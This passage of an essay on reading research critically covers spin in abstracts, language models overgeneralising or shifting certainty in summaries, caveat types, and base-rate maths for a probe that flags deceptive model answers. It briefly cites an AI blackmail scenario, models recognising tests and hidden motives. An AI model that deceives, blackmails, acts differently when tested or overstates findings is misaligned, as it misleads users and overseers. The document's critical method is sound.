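Conclusions in the main text had spin about as often as those in the abstract. The results section of the main text had less spin, so it is a better place to check a claim. Rates also vary between fields. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* reported spin in 40 of 51 abstracts.

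Boutron's team then tested whether spin influences readers by randomly assigning 300 clinicians to read a cancer trial's abstract either with its original spin or rewritten without it (*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, 2014). Clinicians who read the original rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), a modest effect with an interval that nearly reaches zero. They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, so they seem to have noticed a problem and been swayed anyway.

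*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes one of the pairs, from a trial that compared two treatments for advanced breast cancer. The rate of disease progression on the new treatment could have been anywhere from 26% lower to 14% higher than on the older one. The trial's investigators concluded that the new treatment was "at least as effective", and Boutron's team changed this to "not more effective". Boutron's team also added results missing from the original abstract, including slightly more deaths on the new treatment (35.4% compared with 33.5%), so the clinicians' ratings reflect missing results as well as tone. The rewritten conclusion also goes a little too far, because the trial did not rule out a real benefit. "The trial did not show that the new treatment works better" would have been more accurate.

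Stating limitations in an abstract may not make readers more cautious about the results. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) wrote one or two sentences of limitations for each of 30 abstracts and randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract with or without them. Average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with the limitations and 4.6 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

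These experienced readers were already sceptical, so they may have had little confidence to lose. The added sentences also did not change the conclusion. In Yavchitz and colleagues' printed example, readers learn that the underlying studies were small and unblinded, then immediately read that the treatment "significantly increases" the chance of a response. Bott and colleagues did find that caveats had an effect, but they asked how confident the researchers seemed. A reader can notice an author's caution without becoming more cautious about the result.

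### When a language model writes the summary

Many people now read an AI summary instead of the abstract. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts from leading science and medical journals. They looked for conclusions that had become broader, such as when a model turned a finding about the participants into a statement about a whole category of people, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. In one trial, a diabetes drug at two stated doses controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

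When the models summarised abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high as in the abstracts themselves. The worst three, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds. For full articles, the odds were almost five times as high in summaries by the models tested as in summaries of the same articles that experts had written for a medical digest.

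Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But a non-significant difference doesn't mean there was no difference, and 40 of 100 summaries by Claude 3.7 Sonnet contained a broad conclusion, compared with 20 of the 100 abstracts. Some of the changes they counted are nearly harmless, though, such as writing that coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats where the original had "did not". Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, or check whether the summaries kept the stated limitations.

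Newer models still change how certain a claim sounds, though not always upwards. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite scientific findings as they might appear in The New York Times. Another model then judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. These are the results for the largest model they tested from each of three companies:

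| Model | More certain | Less certain | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 70% |

GPT-5.4 understated findings twice as often as it overstated them. By the same measure, human journalists changed the certainty of 24% of these findings, although under different conditions. The percentages are rough, because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. Companies have also released newer models since.

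No prompt or setting reliably prevents the problem. Belem and colleagues told five smaller models to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty. The models still changed the certainty in about 40% of cases, raising it about as often as they lowered it. Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended minimizing the randomness of a model's output, which made broad conclusions much rarer in their tests, but the same setting made the distortion worse in Belem and colleagues' tests. Repeated rewriting can also increase the distortion. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of sentences from X-ray reports more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five.

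Results on other medical text are similar. In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), three models rewrote clinical text and preserved the stated uncertainty in fewer than half of the findings they kept. Most of their errors turned a possibility into a fact.

Language models may favour sweeping statements because they treat such statements as better supported. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), ordinary readers rated claims such as "statins reduce the risk" of heart problems as broader and more credible than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them higher still. Asked how to report a finding from a single study, 64% of people chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment", which ChatGPT-5 chose 52% of the time.

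Spin in an abstract also affects how language models rate a treatment. Yun and colleagues gave the abstracts from the clinicians' trial to 22 models, all now fairly old. Spin raised the models' ratings of the treatment by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians. When they asked the models to look for spin before rating the treatment, the effect fell to 1.14 points.

Some tests are more encouraging. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compares summaries of a single document on knee rehabilitation, written by people and by three recent models. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented nothing when they answered questions about cancer research. But each left out more than 60 points experts had included, and the omissions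 about methods were among the more serious. So an accurate summary can still omit how the researchers built their test.

Most of these studies concern medicine, so the rates may differ for AI safety papers. Even so, a summary is more useful for deciding whether to open a paper than whether to believe it. Before repeating a claim, readers should check its verb, its number and the systems tested against the results section. The abstract alone is a poor substitute. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used a model to score how strongly authors stated their main result in different parts of their papers. In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion, which a model may not have access to if the article is behind a paywall. Readers who use a model can ask it narrow questions, such as "How many of the test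 answers were deceptive?", and then find the answer in the paper.

### Four steps for a reader

A caveat does little good if it stays separate from the claim. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 had to say whether an operation on the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy. It acknowledged that nobody had run a randomised trial and still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". People do the same when they nod at a limitations section and remember the headline. These steps can help:

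1. Restate the claim in one sentence with the caveat attached.
2. Work out what kind of caveat it is.
3. Ask whether the conclusion would survive if the caveat were true.
4. Look for a later test by other people.

For the second step, most caveats fit one of four kinds.

| Kind of caveat | Example | What a reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Range tested | "We studied one model" | Keep the claim, but only for that model |
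| Validity of the measure | "The model may have recognised the test" | Doubt the claim even for the cases tested |
| Size of the effect | "Accuracy rose by two percentage points" | Ask whether that is enough to matter |
| Boilerplate | "Future work should explore other settings" | Ignore it, unless it hides a limit on the range tested |

Caveats about validity are often the most serious, because more data of the same sort won't help. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, running ten thousand more tests gives a more precise measurement of how it behaves when tested, but not of how it behaves otherwise.

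The third step saves work because readers only need to find out whether the caveat is true if the answer affects the conclusion they care about. An engineer choosing a monitoring tool and a scientist studying how models lie may therefore worry about different caveats.

Finally, readers can check the papers that cite the original, ideally finding one by people who had no stake in the result and who tried hard to make a simple alternative work. Kantamneni and colleagues wrote such a paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A later test on a different model may produce a different result without showing that either result is wrong, as with Chen's findings on natural language autoencoders in open models.

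### A probe that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a paper's abstract contains this sentence: "Our probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags only 5% of honest ones." The authors note in their description of the data that half of the test answers were deceptive. A company is considering using the probe on a chatbot that gives one deceptive answer in 1,000.

In a test with 500 deceptive and 500 honest answers, the probe would raise 475 correct flags and 25 false ones, so 95% of its flags would be correct. Among 100,000 of the chatbot's answers, 100 are deceptive and 99,900 are honest:

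100 × 0.95 = 95 correct flags

99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995 false flags

95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 0.019

Only about 2% of the flags would be correct because, as with the invented sabotage monitor, nearly everything the probe checks is honest. In general, if a share p of all answers is deceptive, and the probe catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share w of the honest ones, then

share of flags that are correct = pc / (pc + (1 − p)w)

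With this probe, the result depends heavily on p:

| Deceptive answers | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

With the caveat attached, the claim becomes: "In a test where half the answers were deceptive, the probe caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of honest answers. At those rates, about 98% of its flags would be wrong if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive." The caveat concerns the range of conditions tested, because the authors never tried the probe where deception is rare.

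Given this caveat, a reader can still conclude that the probe catches most deceptive answers, but not that a flagged answer is probably deceptive. If the company blocked every flagged answer automatically, it would block 4,995 honest answers to stop 95 deceptive ones. If staff read the flagged answers instead, they would read 5,090 rather than 100,000 and still see 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, which could be well worth their time. These figures assume that the 95% and the 5% stay the same outside the test, which is optimistic. A later study of real conversations could check this assumption.

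The paper's limitations section also includes the caveat "Results vary between training runs." Across five training runs, the probe caught between 94% and 96% of deceptive answers, and its rate of false flags stayed the same. This variation would not change any decision about the probe, though the caveat sounds worrying, because in the company's case the share of correct flags would range only from 1.85% to 1.89%. Someone who read only the limitations section would have found this harmless caveat and missed the decisive one, which appears in the paper as an ordinary detail of the data.

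### Giving candour too much weight, or too little

Disclosing a weakness doesn't correct it, but readers tend to trust authors who admit weaknesses and sometimes extend that trust to the result. The probe would raise just as many false flags if the paper didn't mention them. Similarly, Anthropic's openness about its blackmail scenario does not make the 96% blackmail rate a measure of real-world risk.

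Admitting a specific problem is some evidence of care. Authors who report a check that went badly have at least run the check, and they have made their own case weaker by publishing the result. They can write "more research is needed" without doing either, so it is no evidence of care.

Readers are equally wrong to treat every stated limitation as a refutation. All studies have limitations, so a reader who rejected every study that stated one would trust only those that stated none. People who already dislike a company or a method are probably most likely to make this mistake. For instance, a critic could dismiss natural language autoencoders because they invent details. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scored their automated auditors on how often they found a model's hidden motive, so the result already included any harm from invented details, and the auditors still did better with the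 tool. The team's choice of network layer, which relied on earlier work, is a better reason for doubt.

Readers may excuse a serious limitation because the authors disclosed it, or make too much of a minor one for the same reason. One way to avoid both errors is to imagine that a hostile critic found the limitation and the authors never mentioned it. The authors' disclosure doesn't make a limitation harmless if it would seem devastating in that case, or important if it would seem petty.

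### Limitations that nobody mentions

Some authors state no limitations. Al Azher and colleagues cite a figure that 27% of biomedical papers don't mention any. An omission isn't always suspicious, since the authors may have run out of space or not seen the problem. Someone reading a summary should check the full paper before concluding that it has no caveats, because whoever wrote the summary, human or machine, may have dropped them.

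An unstated limitation should worry a reader more than a stated one if it could change the conclusion and the authors must have known about it. The probe paper could report in a few words how many of its test answers were deceptive, a number its authors know. If it gave the 95% without that number, readers would be right to wonder what else was missing. They should be less suspicious if the paper did not test a much larger model, which may have been beyond the authors' budget. A missing comparison with a simple method falls in between. The comparison is often easy to run, so its absence suggests that the authors either didn't think of it or didn't like the result.

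Readers can sometimes spot omissions by comparing what the authors set out to measure with what they report, but this requires the full paper or a public plan. In the breast cancer trial that Yun and colleagues reprint, the treatments did not differ significantly on one of the secondary measures, the time until treatment failed. The original abstract omitted that measure from both its methods and its results, so people who read only the abstract could not have known about it.

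### Writing down expectations first

Medical researchers often publicly register what a trial will measure before it begins. This makes it harder to switch to a more flattering measure later, and it may also discourage spin. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* covers acupuncture trials without a significant main result. Spin appeared in the abstract's conclusions in 13 of 27 trials registered in advance (48%) and 17 of 26 unregistered ones (65%). With so few trials, chance could explain the difference, and careful researchers may be more likely to register.

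Readers can borrow the idea at almost no cost. Before opening a paper, they can write down what result would change their mind, as Casper did when he published ten predictions about Anthropic's SAE paper. The company considering the probe might write: "We will use this if at least one flag in five is correct when one answer in 1,000 is deceptive." Rearranging the formula gives the highest rate of false flags that would meet this standard:

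w = (0.001 × 0.95 × 4) / 0.999 ≈ 0.0038

For at least one flag in five to be correct, the probe can raise no more than four false flags for each correct one. It would therefore have to flag fewer than about 0.4% of honest answers by mistake, and the abstract's 5% is about 13 times too high. A reader who had done this calculation would look first at the 5% instead of being impressed by the 95%, as they probably would be otherwise.

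A written standard also restrains sceptics. If another team later built a probe that caught as many deceptive answers and wrongly flagged only 0.3% of honest ones, a sceptic who had agreed to the standard could not easily dismiss the probe on the grounds that most of its flags were still wrong.
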